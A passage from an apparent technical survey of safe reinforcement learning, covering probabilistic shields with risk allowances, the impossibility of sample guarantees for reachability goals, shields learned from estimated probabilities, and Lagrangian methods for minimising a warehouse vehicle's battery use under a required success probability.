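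The shield's calculation assumes that the agent will act as safely as possible later on, but nothing forces it to. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge this problem and consider the opposite assumption, that all later choices are as dangerous as possible. That would give a real guarantee, but it can leave the agent with no permitted action. In the example, even choosing *A* at the first state could be followed by three uses of *B*, with a risk of 0.27, so the shield would have to block every action.

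Heck and colleagues measured the gap on a power-management task, using a shield that limits the difference between an action's risk and the lowest risk in that state. The shield allowed every action chosen by an agent that ignored safety, and this agent entered an unsafe state with probability 0.479, although the limit on the total was 0.01.

A natural fix is to keep a running total of the extra risk, where each risky choice adds its own extra risk multiplied by the probability that the run reaches that choice. In the chain, the first *B* adds 0.1. A second would add 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and bring the total to 0.19, so the shield blocks the second *B*. This works for the chain, but Heck and colleagues show that it fails at a fork.

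Suppose chance sends the agent left or right with probability 0.5 each. On either side the agent can choose a safe action or a fatal one, and the limit on total risk is 0.5. An agent that chooses the fatal action on only one side has a total risk of 0.5, which is acceptable, but an agent that chooses it on both sides is certain to die. The shield allows this because each run passes through only one side, so the running total doesn't include the risk from the other. On either side, the fatal action adds 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which is within the limit.

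Heck and colleagues use this example to prove that, for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are models in which no shield can keep every agent within the limit without interfering with some safe agent. The proof covers any shield that bases its decision on the run so far and the agent's current choice. If such a shield allows the fatal action on the left, it has to block that action on the right, which interferes with a safe agent that would take it only on the right.

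The shield's allowed actions can still be fixed in advance. Heck and colleagues start with a shield that allows only the safest actions. They go through a log of the agent's past choices and add each one if the most dangerous policy that the enlarged set permits still meets the limit. On a drone delivery task with a limit of 0.2, this shield allowed 66% of the choices of an agent that ignored safety, with a total risk of 0.200. The shield without any tolerance for risk allowed 21%. The order of the log matters, because whichever side of the fork appears first can use the whole limit. The method can also run while the agent is learning, provided the shield changes only between runs. If it changed during a run, each side of the fork could use the whole limit.

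These shields use the history of the run so far. Heck and colleagues also built versions that use only the current state, and these were much stricter on several tasks. In a small corridor with a pit and a limit of 0.1, the shield with memory allowed 20% of the choices, compared with 2% for the one without.

### The river with a risk limit of 0.02

With a limit of $\delta = 0.02$, a shield that checks each action leaves the river robot waiting forever. A robot that flips a coin once, taking the bridge on heads and staying at A on tails, succeeds with probability 0.48, and no policy within the limit does better.

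To see why, let $x$ be the probability that the robot ever takes the bridge and $y$ the probability that it ever takes the ice. Its risk is $0.04x + 0.10y$ and its chance of success is $0.96x + 0.90y$. For each unit of risk, the bridge gives 24 units of success and the ice only 9. The robot should therefore use all of its allowed risk on the bridge, which gives $x = 0.5$ and $y = 0$, as the coin does.

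No memoryless policy comes close, for the same reason as in the three-state model of Omidi and colleagues. If a memoryless policy gives the robot any chance of leaving A, the robot is certain to leave eventually, with a risk of at least 0.04. The only memoryless policy within the limit is therefore to wait in A forever.

Memory without randomness doesn't help either. Nothing changes while the robot waits, so a deterministic rule can only fix the step at which it leaves, or have it stay forever. Its risk is again 0, 0.04 or 0.10. The robot needs to make a random choice and remember that it has already made it.

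### An allowance for risk

In their 2025 paper on probabilistic shielding, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues put this memory into the state. Each state of their enlarged model is a pair $(s,q)$, where $q$ is the agent's remaining risk allowance. The agent starts with $q = \delta$. At every step it chooses the probability $v_a$ of taking each action $a$, and it also assigns an allowance $\alpha(s')$ to every state $s'$ it might enter next. The choice has to satisfy two conditions:

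$$\sum_a v_a \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\,\alpha(s') \le q \qquad\text{and}\qquad \alpha(s') \ge \beta(s') \ \text{ for every } s'.$$

The first condition requires that the average of the new allowances not exceed the current one. In the second, $\beta$ is a certified upper bound on $W$ that can be computed with interval iteration or a related method. This condition prevents the agent from setting an allowance for a state that is lower than it can meet. An unsafe state has $\beta = 1$, so an action uses up allowance in proportion to its probability of entering one.

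The bound $\beta$ must also pass the test from optimistic value iteration, which means that one more update does not raise it in any state. This ensures that the agent never gets stuck, because every state has at least one action that keeps the average of $\beta$ over the next states within the current allowance. The agent can take that action and give each next state an allowance equal to its $\beta$.

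At the river, with exact bounds, the robot starts in state (A, 0.02). It can take the bridge with probability 0.5 and wait with probability 0.5, assigning 0.04 to B and 0 to A:

$$0.5 \times 0.04 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.02.$$

If the robot crosses the bridge, it is in state (B, 0.04). For the walk from there, assigning an allowance of 0 to the depot and 0.04 to B gives 0.02 × 1 + 0.48 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.04, so the robot can keep walking. If it waits, it is in state (A, 0), where it can no longer cross the bridge because B requires an allowance of at least 0.04. The coin policy is memoryless in the enlarged model because an allowance of 0.02 at A means that the robot has not flipped the coin, and an allowance of 0 means that the coin came up tails.

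The allowance may rise from 0.02 to 0.04 at the bridge because the limit in any such lottery applies only to the average over the draw.

At the fork, the agent can assign 1 to the left and 0 to the right, or the reverse, or 0.5 to each. It cannot assign 1 to both, because the average would then be 1. The enlarged model avoids the impossibility result of Heck and colleagues by requiring the agent to divide the allowance before the random move to the left or right. Their shields have no information about what the agent would have done on the other side of the fork.

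The agent is usually a neural network, which needs a fixed set of outputs. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues have it output two actions, a preferred one and a second one. Two are enough because the limit adds only one inequality to the choice of probabilities. If the preferred action fits the allowance, the agent takes it. If only the second fits, the program mixes the two, giving the preferred action as much probability as the allowance permits. In the example of the bridge and waiting, each gets probability 0.5.

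### What the theorems guarantee

Every memoryless policy in the enlarged model enters an unsafe state with probability at most $\delta$. The proof of this safety theorem is by induction on the number of steps. Within zero steps, an agent in a safe state has a risk of 0, which is no more than its allowance. Suppose the risk within $n$ steps is at most the allowance in every state. Then the risk within $n+1$ steps is the average of the $n$-step risks from the next states, which is at most the average of their allowances. The first condition keeps that average within the current allowance. The bound therefore holds for every $n$, and so also with no limit on the number of steps.

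The guarantee does not depend on what the agent has learned, so it applies from the first training run. But it only limits the probability of harm in each run, so with a limit of 0.01, an agent may still fail ten times on average in 1,000 training runs.

The theorem assumes that the designer knows the transition probabilities that matter for safety, and that $\beta$ at the starting state is at most $\delta$. The designer doesn't need to know about the rewards or features such as Pac-Man's dots.

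The optimality theorem concerns the discounted reward that the agent can still earn. If $\beta$ equals $W$ exactly, the best policy in the enlarged model is also the best of all policies that meet the limit in the original one, including those with memory. If $\beta$ is only an upper bound, the agent may lose some reward, but the loss shrinks to 0 as $\beta$ approaches $W$. This last result also requires Slater's condition, that some policy has a risk strictly below the limit. Suppose the robot started at B with a limit of 0.04. Its lowest achievable risk there is exactly 0.04, so any overestimate would put $\beta$ above the limit and the designer could not build the shield.

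In the river example, a loose bound lowers the robot's chance of success but keeps the safety guarantee intact. If $\beta(B)$ is 0.05 instead of 0.04, the robot has to assign at least 0.05 to B, so it can take the bridge with probability at most 0.4. Its chance of success falls from 0.48 to 0.384, and its true risk falls from 0.02 to 0.016.

The reward at the river is not discounted, so the 2025 theorem does not cover it. In their 2026 paper, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues extend the result to undiscounted rewards and bound the loss. If $e$ is the largest error of $\beta$ and the total reward always lies between $-B$ and $B$, the loss is at most

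$$2B \cdot \frac{e}{e + \delta - \beta(s_0)},$$

where $s_0$ is the starting state. For the loose bound at the river, $B = 1$, $e = 0.01$, $\delta = 0.02$ and $\beta(A) = 0$, so the loss is at most 0.67. The actual loss is 0.096, so the formula is very cautious here. With an error of $10^{-6}$, which interval iteration can reach, it guarantees a loss of at most 0.0001. The denominator also shows why a limit close to the lowest achievable risk is difficult: the smaller the gap between $\delta$ and $\beta(s_0)$, the more accurate $\beta$ has to be.

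None of this makes the robot cross, because in state (A, 0.02) it can keep its whole allowance and wait, and without discounting, waiting looks as good as flipping the coin. The thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) gives a general reason why a shield is unsuited to this problem. If an agent has two actions, $a$ and $b$, and must choose $a$ at least once, a shield that enforces this must at some point replace $b$ with $a$, even if the agent would have chosen $a$ one step later. Similarly, a shield that forced the robot off the bank after 100 waits would interfere with a robot that was about to leave after 101. The incentive to cross has to come from the objective, through discounting or a rule that prefers actions that make progress.

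### Tests on grids, a data buffer and Pac-Man

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested their method on six tasks.

| Task | States | Risk limit | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured zones and bombs, small grid | 81 | 0.05 | 25,000 |
| Coloured zones and bombs, large grid | 900 | 0.05 | 100,000 |
| Bridge over lava, version 1 | 400 | 0.01 | 200,000 |
| Bridge over lava, version 2 | 400 | 0.01 | 200,000 |
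| Media streaming | 462 | 0.001 | 25,000 |
| Pac-Man with one ghost | over 100,000 | 0.01 | 500,000 |

On the grids, the agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching certain zones, and its moves sometimes go in the wrong direction. In media streaming, the agent chooses between a fast and a slow download to keep a data buffer from running empty, and it may use the fast one at most 20 times in 40 steps. The state includes a count of the fast downloads so far, so states that exceed the limit can be treated as unsafe. For Pac-Man, the safety model again leaves out the coins, and the 0.01 limit applies to the probability of ever being caught, whereas Jansen and colleagues looked only ten steps ahead.

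The learning algorithm was PPO, a widely used method that improves a neural network's policy in small steps. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared PPO with their shield to plain PPO, which ignores the limit, and to two methods that try to learn to respect it. PPO-Lagrangian subtracts a penalty for harm from the reward and adjusts the penalty's size during training. CPO restricts each policy update so that the estimated harm stays within the limit.

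The shielded agent kept to the limit throughout training on every task. On the four grid tasks, its average reward reached or nearly reached the maximum of 1. PPO-Lagrangian and CPO also seemed to learn to stay within the limit, but neither earned a good reward on every task. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues suspected that such strict limits slowed these two methods down, so they repeated the comparison with a limit of 0.5. CPO then found the best policy for the small grid and for media streaming, but much more slowly than the shielded agent. PPO-Lagrangian did not settle on a good policy for either. On both bridge tasks and the large grid, neither method settled on a good policy within a million steps. The results with the 0.5 limit are averages of only three runs.

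The shield slowed PPO's learning slightly on most tasks and much more on the bridge tasks, where the shortest way to the goal leads straight past the lava. Plain PPO learned this dangerous route almost at once. The shielded agent had to find a way across the bridge in one version and a long detour around the lava in the other, with no reward until it reached the goal. It still needed at most about 100,000 steps on any task.

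The comparison favours the shield in one respect, because the shielded agent receives the exact probabilities of slipping into the lava before its first step, while PPO-Lagrangian and CPO have to learn about the danger by falling in.

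## Two environments that look alike: learning reachability from samples

Most reinforcement-learning agents have to estimate transition probabilities from their own trials. If the task has no deadline, no fixed number of trials is enough in every environment. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) prove this with two environments that can look the same for a very long time but require different actions.

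### Two actions, swapped

Each environment has three states: the start $g$, the goal $h$ and a dead end $q$. The agent cannot leave $h$ or $q$. In $g$ it can choose between two actions.

- In environment 1, $a_1$ takes the agent to $h$ with probability $p$, and $a_2$ takes it to $q$ with probability $p$.
- In environment 2, $a_1$ takes the agent to $q$ with probability $p$, and $a_2$ takes it to $h$ with probability $p$.

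Otherwise the agent stays in $g$ and can try again. An agent that always takes the right action therefore reaches $h$ with probability 1, however small $p$ is, while one that always takes the wrong action reaches it with probability 0.

The agent can tell which environment it is in as soon as it sees a single exit from $g$. Until then, every trial has the same result in both. If $p$ is one in a million, a learner has a 0.905 probability of seeing no exit in 100,000 trials, in which case it has no evidence for preferring either action.

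### How many samples the learner needs

A PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee means that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the policy learned from $N$ samples has a chance of success within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. In this section, $\delta$ is the permitted chance that learning fails, not the risk limit it denoted in earlier sections. $N$ may depend on $\varepsilon$, $\delta$ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities, because the learner doesn't know them.

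To find out how large $N$ must be, we compare the results of any policy in the two environments. Both actions leave $g$ with the same probability, so the agent is certain to leave eventually. Whichever action it leaves by leads to $h$ in one environment and to $q$ in the other, so the policy's probabilities of success in the two environments add up to 1. If $\varepsilon$ is below 1/2, no policy can be within $\varepsilon$ of the best in both.

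If the learner has seen no exit, its data are equally likely in both environments, so it is equally likely to choose any given policy in both. Its chance of choosing a good policy for environment 1 and its chance of choosing a good one for environment 2 add up to at most 1, so in at least one environment its chance of choosing a good policy is at most 1/2.

The learner sees no exit in $N$ samples with probability at least $(1-p)^N$. In the less favourable environment, it fails with probability at least half of that, so a guarantee requires

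$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-p)^N \le \delta, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad N \ge \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}.$$

The inequality changes direction because $\log(1-p)$ is negative. With $\delta = 0.1$, the learner needs at least 16 samples at $p = 0.1$, about 1,609 at $p = 0.001$, and about 1.6 million at $p = 0.000001$. No fixed $N$ is large enough for every $p$. The bound holds even if the learner has a simulator that can start from any state.

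For this pair, the number of samples in the bound is also sufficient. A learner that takes this many samples in $g$, and tosses a coin if it has seen no exit, fails with probability at most $\delta$. The only difficulty is that the designer must know $p$ to use the formula.

Discounted rewards do have PAC guarantees, and the same two environments show why. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and $p = 0.000001$, always taking the right action has a value of about 0.0001, and always taking the wrong one has a value of 0. A learner that chooses wrongly therefore falls short of the best value by only about 0.0001, which is within any realistic error tolerance.

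### Which tasks have a guarantee

Yang and colleagues prove that a temporal-logic formula has a PAC guarantee in every environment only if it is finitary. A formula is finitary if, for some fixed number $H$, the first $H$ steps of any run determine whether the run satisfies it. "Reach $h$ within 100 steps" is finitary, but "eventually reach $h$" is not, because an agent that hasn't reached $h$ yet may still reach it later.

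The proof constructs a pair of environments for every formula that is not finitary. Each of these formulas allows a loop that the agent can repeat any number of times without determining whether the formula is satisfied. In the night patrol example, the hospital robot could patrol while it is in the part of the model corresponding to $g$. It would keep patrolling forever if it exited to $h$ and get stuck if it exited to $q$, so satisfying the patrol formula would be the same problem as reaching $h$.

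For finitary formulas, Yang and colleagues show that an existing algorithm has the required guarantee. Its sample bound grows polynomially with the number of states and actions, but one term grows with the fourth power of $H$, so the bound becomes large for long deadlines.

"Never enter $q$" is not finitary either. The right action satisfies it with probability 1 and the wrong action with probability 0, and again the learner cannot tell them apart until it has seen an exit. This matters when estimating risk from a record of safe operation. If an agent has taken an action 100,000 times without harm, the designer can conclude with 95% confidence that the risk per step is below about 0.00003. That limits the risk over 1,000 further steps to about 0.03. Over an unlimited run it gives no limit below 1, because repeating an action with any fixed positive risk is certain to cause harm eventually.

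### Fifteen algorithms on the same pair

Yang and colleagues also tested the effect on existing algorithms. They built 15 algorithms by combining three standard learning rules with five ways of turning a temporal-logic formula into rewards, three of them by Hahn and colleagues. They lowered $p$ from 0.1 to 0.001 in five steps and trained each algorithm with between 10 and 100,000 samples. They repeated the training many times to estimate how often the learned policy's chance of success came within 0.1 of the best possible.

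In the results they discuss in detail, this success rate rose from 0 to 1 in an S-shaped curve for every $p$, but later when $p$ was smaller. Each step divided $p$ by about 3.2, and the number of samples needed for a 90% success rate grew exponentially with the number of steps. A requirement proportional to $1/p$, like the one in the formula, would grow in this way. The results were similar for the other algorithms and for a grid world with sticky floors and trap cells.

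The researchers could measure a success rate in these experiments because they knew $p$ and could repeat the training. Someone who trains one agent in an unfamiliar environment doesn't know which curve applies or how far along that curve the agent is.

### Translating the goal into discounted rewards

Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that no translation of the goal into a discounted reward works for all transition probabilities. A designer therefore can't rely on such a translation to take advantage of the PAC guarantees that exist for discounted rewards. The river example showed how the usual reward of 1 can favour a less reliable route, but the 2021 result covers every reward function, including those that depend on the whole history.

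In their example, the agent can gamble or wait. Gambling takes it to the goal with probability $p_1$ and otherwise to a dead end. Waiting takes it to a side room, which it leaves for the goal with probability $r$ at each step. The designer knows the states and actions but has to choose the reward and $\gamma$ without knowing $p_1$ or $r$.

Suppose first that $p_1 = 1$ and $r = 0$. Gambling always succeeds and waiting never does, so a correct reward function must give gambling a higher expected total by some margin. Because of discounting, rewards after some step $t$ can change the total by at most half of this margin. Now let $r$ be slightly above 0, so small that an agent in the side room is almost certainly still there at step $t$, and let $p_1$ be slightly below 1. The expected rewards barely change, so the learner still gambles, even though waiting now succeeds with probability 1 and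 gambling doesn't.

This doesn't contradict the earlier result that a high enough $\gamma$ leads to the right policy, because $\gamma$ in that result may depend on the transition probabilities.

The loss in the example can be small, since $p_1$ may be very close to 1. But Alur and colleagues also rule out translations that preserve near-optimality. Suppose $p_1$ is 0.5. If $r = 0$, gambling is best and waiting has no chance of success. If $r$ is one in a billion, waiting is best and succeeds with probability 1, so gambling is now 0.5 worse than the best policy. With a discounted reward, a policy that was best before a small enough change in the probabilities remains nearly best after it. A discounted reward therefore cannot separate good policies from bad ones both when $r = 0$ and when $r$ is positive but very small.

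The proof also covers translations that modify the environment, for example by adding an automaton or an artificial goal state, as long as each step of the new environment uses a limited number of steps of the old one. Alur and colleagues leave open whether a translation without this restriction could work. The method of Omidi and colleagues uses long-run average rewards, which can express reachability and safety exactly. But the values of these rewards jump in the same way, so they do not restore the guarantee.

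### Knowledge that restores a guarantee

All these results concern algorithms that must work in every environment. A designer who knows something about the environment can do better.

A lower limit on the transition probabilities helps most directly. Suppose every possible transition has probability at least $p_{\min} = 0.001$. If an action has an exit from $g$, a learner that takes the action $n$ times misses the exit with probability at most $0.999^n$, which is below 1% after 4,603 tries. If the learner has seen no exit by then, it can treat the exit as nonexistent. A designer may be able to read $p_{\min}$ from a simulator's code. For a physical river, trials alone can't establish it, because they can't rule out a rarer event.

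*Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) lists other assumptions researchers have used, such as a limit on how long runs take, a known mixing time (roughly, how long the process takes to settle into its long-run behaviour), or a known graph of possible transitions. The graph would distinguish the two environments of Yang and colleagues, since it shows which action can lead to $h$, but it is not enough in general. Suppose each action leaves $g$ with probability $p$ and can lead to either state, but one action leads to $h$ in 90% of its exits and the other in 10%. Swapping the actions doesn't change the graph, so the learner again has to wait for exits. Yang and colleagues note that Fu and Topcu's algorithm, which Jothimurugan and colleagues cite for the known graph, also needs to know how long the MDP takes to reach a steady state.

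A deadline makes the task finitary and removes the need for such knowledge. If the agent has to reach $h$ within 1,000 steps and $p$ is one in a million, even the right action succeeds with a probability of about 0.001, so a learner with a permitted error of 0.1 may choose either action. At $p = 0.001$, the right action succeeds with probability 0.63, so the choice matters, but exits are common enough for the learner to find. The designer must choose a deadline that suits the task, and the guarantee does not cover anything the agent could achieve after it.

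An algorithm can also report how good its policy is instead of guaranteeing a quality in advance. Yang and colleagues describe one by Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger that runs for a given time and returns a policy with a bound on its error. In a hard environment this bound can be 1, which is uninformative because every policy's error is at most 1.

### Halving the guess at every stage

A learner can also guess $p_{\min}$ and keep lowering the guess. Palasamudram and colleagues use this idea for reachability. At stage $k$, their algorithm sets three values to $1/2^k$: the guess for $p_{\min}$, the policy's permitted error and the permitted chance of failure. It then takes four steps.

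1. It simulates many runs and counts the transitions. The agent mostly follows the best actions from the previous stage, but sometimes acts at random.
2. It subtracts an error margin from each observed frequency. When it computes bounds on the chance of success, it counts the leftover probability as failure for the lower bound and as success for the upper bound.
3. It looks for end components and collapses them. It accepts a set of states as an end component if the agent has tried the actions inside it so often that, according to the current guess, it would almost certainly have found an exit.
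4. It computes the bounds by interval iteration and derives a policy from them.

The early stages can fail in the way the impossibility theorem predicts. At stage 5 the guess is 1/32, so 145 tries of each action are enough if the algorithm allows a 1% chance of missing an exit. In the swapped environments with $p = 0.001$, the probability that none of these 290 tries leads out of $g$ is 0.75. When that happens, the algorithm treats $g$ as a state the agent can never leave and gives it a value of 0.

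At stage 10 the guess falls to 1/1,024, which is below the true $p$. From then on, every stage has a PAC guarantee. The permitted error keeps shrinking, and once it is smaller than the gap between the best deterministic, memoryless policy and the next best, a nearly optimal policy has to be optimal. So, with probability 1, every policy after some stage is optimal, as with the algorithm of Le and colleagues.

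The algorithm cannot determine when it has reached that stage, because the stage depends on $p_{\min}$ and the gap, which are both unknown. Palasamudram and colleagues prove a lower bound on the gap, but it is extremely small. For three states, two actions and probabilities in thousandths, the bound is about $4 \times 10^{-42}$, whereas the true gap in the swapped environments is 1. The permitted error does not get as small as the bound until stage 138.

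The proof also requires an impractical number of runs. It uses a lower bound on the chance that one run contains the rarest transition. With ten states, two actions and a 10% rate of random exploration, this bound is about $10^{-43}$ at stage 10. Palasamudram and colleagues therefore made practical changes in their implementation and tested it ten times on each of nine standard benchmarks.

The policies stopped improving at a median of stage 2 and an average of stage 2.3, much earlier than the theory would suggest. The upper and lower bounds took much longer to converge. On a benchmark that models philosophers sharing forks at a table, the policy settled at stage 2, but the bounds began to converge only around stage 16. At stage 2 the algorithm permits an error of 1/4 and a failure probability of 1/4, so a user has a good policy but only a weak guarantee of its quality. One of the nine benchmarks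 is little use for studying learning, because its highest success probability is 0 and every policy is therefore optimal.

### Shields built from estimates

The shields for Pac-Man and the grid worlds also needed transition probabilities. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot et al., 2026) studies an agent that knows the graph but not the probabilities, and has no simulator where it can safely make mistakes. The agent collects data for the shield while it learns its policy. Every 1,000 training runs, a program re-estimates the probabilities and calculates a new shield.

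The estimates form an interval MDP, in which each transition has a range of possible probabilities. The ranges are wide at first and shrink as data accumulate. A cautious shield, which Brorholt and colleagues call "robust", uses the worst-case probabilities within the ranges, and an optimistic shield uses the best-case ones. If an action's risk is between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, the cautious shield blocks it and the optimistic shield allows it.

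The bridge at the river shows how much evidence a cautious shield can require. Suppose the robot doesn't know that the bridge has a risk of 0.04, and the limit is 0.05. The shield allows the bridge only when the upper end of the robot's estimated range for the risk is at most 0.05. At 99% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality gives an error margin that depends only on the number of trials. If each crossing is one trial, the margin shrinks to 0.01, the gap between the risk and the limit, after about 26,500 crossings, of which about 1,060 would end in the water. Sharper inequalities reduce the number, but the robot would still need several thousand crossings before the shield allowed the bridge.

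If the shield blocks the bridge from the start, the robot never collects this evidence. Brorholt and colleagues observed the same problem. A cautious shield blocks actions with little data as well as those that have proved dangerous, so its estimates for the blocked actions never improve. Their agent therefore ignores the shield on 5% of its steps and chooses at random among all actions. When they restricted the random choices to actions the shield permitted, the agent missed better routes in two of the five test environments.

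The shield looks a fixed number of steps ahead and permits actions with an estimated risk of at most 5% over that period. If no action meets this limit, it permits those with an estimated risk within one percentage point of the lowest. The table compares look-aheads in two environments, averaged over 100 repetitions. In "crossroads", the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but risky one, and both take 100 steps. In "gravity", it collects rewards near a gravity well without falling in. "Unsafe" is the probability that a run of the final policy enters an unsafe state.

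| Steps ahead | Crossroads: reward | Crossroads: unsafe | Gravity: reward | Gravity: unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 9.57 | 40.1% | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| 25 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 22.16 | 21.5% |
| 75 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 13.55 | 6.9% |
| 100 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 200 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 1.24 | 1.5% |

At the crossroads, a shield with a 75-step look-ahead does not change the final policy, while one with a 100-step look-ahead eliminates the risk. In the gravity environment, each increase in the look-ahead makes the agent safer but lowers its reward. A shield with the true probabilities does better there, with a reward of 19.86 and a risk of 4.5%.

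Caution about the estimates did not always make the agent safer. In a test where an aircraft has to avoid another plane, the standard cautious shield led to a final policy that was unsafe in about 8% of runs. The agent had found an imperfect route early and used it often, so the ranges along this route became narrow. Other routes might have been safer, but their ranges were still wide, so the shield kept the agent on the familiar route. Updating the shield more often made the final policy less safe. It was unsafe in 12.9% of runs with an update every 250 runs, compared with 7.0% with an update every 2,000. In the gravity environment, by contrast, updates every 250 runs reduced the risk to 0, but also reduced the reward to −2.32.

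Estimators that give ranges with a statistical guarantee need more data, and their ranges sometimes stayed too wide to be useful. Brorholt and colleagues mostly used a method that narrows the ranges faster but gives no such guarantee. Their shield also ignores the risk an agent has already taken in a run, so even exact estimates would not guarantee that total risk stays within 5%.

### What safety during learning can mean

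If an agent must learn from experience which actions are dangerous, there is no guarantee that it will do so without harm. Whatever its method of exploration, an agent that explores until its first exit ends in $q$ with probability at least 1/2 in at least one of the two swapped environments, because any policy's probabilities of reaching $h$ in the two environments add up to 1. If reaching $q$ means that a robot is destroyed, the experiment that reveals the right action is as likely as not to destroy the robot.

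A designer who knows some safe actions in advance can limit the risk in every training run. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Stochastic Stopping Time*, Mazumdar, Wisniewski and Bujorianu (2024) assume that a run has a known maximum length $T$ and that every state next to an unsafe one has a known action that cannot lead directly to an unsafe state. To keep the risk of a run to at most $\ell$, the agent takes the safe action with probability at least $1 - \ell/T$ at each step. Each step adds at most $\ell/T$ to the risk, so the total over the run is at most $\ell$.

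With $\ell = 0.05$ and $T = 100$, the agent takes the safe action in 99.95% of its steps in these states and can explore freely elsewhere. It therefore tries another action in these states at most about once in 20 runs. If it learned only from such steps, the 4,603 tries from the earlier example would take about 92,000 runs.

After each run, the algorithm of Mazumdar and colleagues looks for a more rewarding policy that would meet the limit even if the estimated risks were too low by a generous margin. It uses the safe policy only when it finds no such policy. With high probability, the agent therefore stays within the limit in every run while its policy improves. Mazumdar and colleagues tested this on one example with five states and a risk limit of 0.5, and the agent stayed within the limit throughout.

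As with the risk allowance, the limit applies to each run, not to training as a whole. Also, not every designer can supply what the method requires. At the river, for example, the robot's only action at B can take it straight into the water, and a robot that waits at A may never finish its run.

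## A warehouse vehicle: minimising cost under a required success probability

A risk limit keeps a robot out of danger and a reward for arriving encourages it to reach its goal, but neither makes it save battery. Pan, Wu and colleagues motivate *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* with a driverless warehouse vehicle that must, with probability at least $p$, reach a loading dock without hitting any workers, while using as little battery as possible.

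Suppose the vehicle has these options. The numbers are invented, and a real warehouse would demand far safer routes.

| Option | Battery used | Probability of reaching the dock safely |
|---|---|---|
| Main aisle | 4 | 0.90 |
| Side corridor | 10 | 0.98 |
| Outer loop | 30 | 0.99 |
| Stay parked | 0 | 0 |

A vehicle that maximises its reach-avoid probability takes the outer loop, which raises that probability by one percentage point over the side corridor but uses three times as much battery. It would take the loop even if doing so used 3,000 units, because battery use does not appear in the Bellman equation for $V$. If the vehicle only minimised battery use, it would stay parked, since that uses the least battery.

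The designer can combine the two aims by writing $C(\pi)$ for the expected battery use of a policy and solving

$$\min_\pi\; C(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr{}_\pi(\text{goal before unsafe}) \ge p.$$

With $p = 0.95$, the best single route is the side corridor, but the vehicle can use less battery by choosing at random between the corridor and the main aisle. If it takes the main aisle with probability 0.375 and the corridor otherwise, it succeeds with probability exactly 0.95 and uses 7.75 units on average. Success above the threshold has no value in the objective, so the optimal policy gives up all of it to save battery. A designer who requires 0.95 should therefore not expect a higher success probability.

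### Putting a price on failure

This is a constrained MDP, in which the agent optimises one expected total and keeps others within limits. The usual way to solve it is the Lagrangian method, which replaces the limit with a price $\lambda \ge 0$ on failure. If $F(\pi)$ is the probability that the vehicle does not reach the dock safely, the limit is $F(\pi) \le 0.05$ and the Lagrangian is

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = C(\pi) + \lambda\,\big(F(\pi) - 0.05\big).$$

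For a fixed $\lambda$, minimising $L$ is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem with a single reward, so we can use any standard algorithm. The difficulty is finding the right $\lambda$. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard rule, which is to raise $\lambda$ while the agent misses its requirement and lower it while the agent exceeds it.

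In the warehouse, the failure penalty $\lambda$ starts at 0 and the vehicle stays parked, so it is certain to fail. Once $\lambda$ passes about 4.4, the main aisle has a lower total cost than staying parked. The aisle fails in 10% of runs, which is too many, so $\lambda$ keeps rising. At $\lambda = 75$, the total cost is 4 + 7.5 = 11.5 for the aisle and 10 + 1.5 = 11.5 for the corridor. Above that value the vehicle takes the corridor, which fails in only 2% of runs, so $\lambda$ falls again.

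The Lagrange multiplier then moves back and forth around 75. Each period on the aisle raises it in proportion to 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05, and each period in the corridor lowers it in proportion to 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.03. These changes balance when the vehicle spends three periods in eight on the aisle, the same 0.375 share as in the random choice. With the multiplier at 75, the Lagrangian is 11.5 − 75 × 0.05 = 7.75, which equals the lowest battery use within the limit. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that these two values are equal whenever some policy meets every limit with room to spare.

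Even the correct multiplier $\lambda$ doesn't guarantee the right policy. At $\lambda = 75$, the aisle, the corridor and every mixture of them have the same Lagrangian, so a learner can settle on the aisle, which breaks the limit. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues describe an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the remaining time as possible in another. They show that no fixed weighting of the rewards for the three regions ensures that the agent learns to do this. They instead include the multiplier in the state and keep updating it while the agent operates. The agent then meets its requirements in the long run, but this guarantee doesn't hold if the updates stop and the agent keeps its current policy.

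*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) criticises methods that learn the task and its safety limits together because they satisfy the limits only on average. For the vehicle, that means a success rate of 0.95 over many deliveries, some of which have only a 0.90 chance of success.

### When a cost limit is a probability limit

The Lagrangian method requires an expected total, so a limit on a probability has to be rewritten as a limit on an expected total. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (Geibel and Wysotzki, 2005) gave an early version of this step, defining risk as the probability of entering an "error state" and converting it with the same reduction as for goals. A run that ends in an error state incurs a single undiscounted cost of 1.

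The algorithm starts with a weight of 0 on the task reward, so it first learns the safest policy. If even this policy exceeds the risk limit, no policy can meet it. Otherwise the algorithm raises the weight step by step until the risk becomes too high. On a grid of 36 squares with a risk limit of 0.13, the safest policy had an average value of 0.442. The most rewarding policy had a value of 0.46 but exceeded the limit on two squares. The algorithm stopped at a policy that was between these two and stayed within the limit.

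Many later methods instead limit the expected discounted sum of safety costs, which *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes as one of the most popular constraints. This sum can differ from the probability of harm in two ways.

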